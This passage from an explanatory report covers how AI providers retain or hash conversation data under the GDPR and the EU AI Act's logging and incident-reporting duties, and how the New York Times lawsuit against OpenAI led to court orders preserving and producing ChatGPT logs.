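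A provider may keep digests even if they are personal data. According to the EDPB's 2025 summary, pseudonymising data needs no separate legal basis, because the basis for the original processing covers it. The provider must still protect the digests and limit how long it keeps them, as it would with the text. The definition of personal data could change, as SKW Schwarz (2026), a German law firm, reported that EU negotiations over amendments to the GDPR had touched on it.

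The US Federal Trade Commission is also sceptical of hashing. The Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec notes that in July 2024 the commission published a piece titled "No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous".

### What the EU's AI Act requires companies to record

Privacy law limits what a company may keep, while the EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs. The logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, credit assessment or policing. The Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (see the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk by default. If a recruitment firm builds a tool on an OpenAI model to rank job applicants, the firm is normally the provider of the high-risk system, and an employer that uses the tool is its deployer.

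Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records should help identify risks, let providers monitor a system after selling it, and let deployers monitor how it works. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

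The Act also requires reports on serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The table compares these duties.

| Duty | Who has it | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in event logging and keep the logs for at least six months | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
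| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and investigate them | Probably the same in practice |
| Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |

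The logging duties were due to start for stand-alone high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. National Law Review reports the new date for stand-alone systems, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, notes that they rolled back nothing already in force. As of December 2026, the Article 55 duty therefore applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the three logging articles don't yet bind anyone.

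These articles require records of events, but generally not the content of conversations. For the recruitment tool, an entry with the time, the software version, the applicant's reference number, the score and a hash of the application would probably satisfy the wording of Article 12. Only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as face recognition in a crowd, must log the input that led to a match.

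The purposes of logging may require companies to record more than the law's wording does. If a rejected applicant alleged discrimination, the hash could confirm that the application she presented was the one the tool had scored. Investigators would still need the other applications to find out whether the tool had treated similar candidates differently. The European Commission may clarify how much detail companies need to record, at least for monitoring after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027.

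The duty to report and investigate incidents gives companies more reason to keep text. Suppose a hospital's triage system tells a patient to stay at home and the patient dies. The provider has to report the death within ten days of learning of it and investigate the cause. If it had kept only a hash of the exchange, it would have to ask the hospital or the family for a copy. Article 73 doesn't tell companies to store conversations in case of an incident, but a company without them may struggle to explain what went wrong. A provider may also learn of an incident, and so have to report it, long after a 30-day log has expired.

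Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned selling AI systems meant to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The July regulation lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard, and suggests that companies running a model through their own website could track and report misuse in line with privacy law. It doesn't require storing prompts. A provider that keeps hashes of its outputs could check whether an unaltered image reported by a victim came from its model.

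### The New York Times order

A court can require a company to keep text that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would normally have erased. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days.

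The order left out two groups of customers. OpenAI stored conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large organisations, but the court clarified at a hearing on May 27 that the order didn't cover them. For API customers with zero data retention, OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers to preserve. The court could have widened the order to include Enterprise conversations, but that would not have recovered conversations OpenAI had never stored.

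OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. In October the company said it still held a limited set of user data from April to September in a secure system, because the Times continued to demand it. Only a small legal and security team could access this data, and OpenAI said it would not give it to the Times or the court at that time.

The publishers did win access to other conversations. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 that OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business, so it did not depend on the preservation order.

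With digests, the publishers might have answered part of their question. They could have tested passages from their own articles against a Bloom filter of ChatGPT's outputs to look for copying. But they could not have learned from the filter whether a user had asked for an article, or how often ChatGPT paraphrased one.

A court's access to the text of conversations could depend on when the provider encodes them. If a provider hashed each conversation as soon as the model had answered and never logged the text, it would have no stored text to hand over, much as OpenAI had none for its zero-retention customers. If it stored the text for 30 days and then replaced it with a hash, a court could order it to stop deleting the text, as one did with OpenAI in 2025. In both cases the court could demand the hashes and the key. Where customers store the conversations themselves, as under the 2026 monitoring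 arrangements, publishers in a similar case could seek the text from the customers instead.
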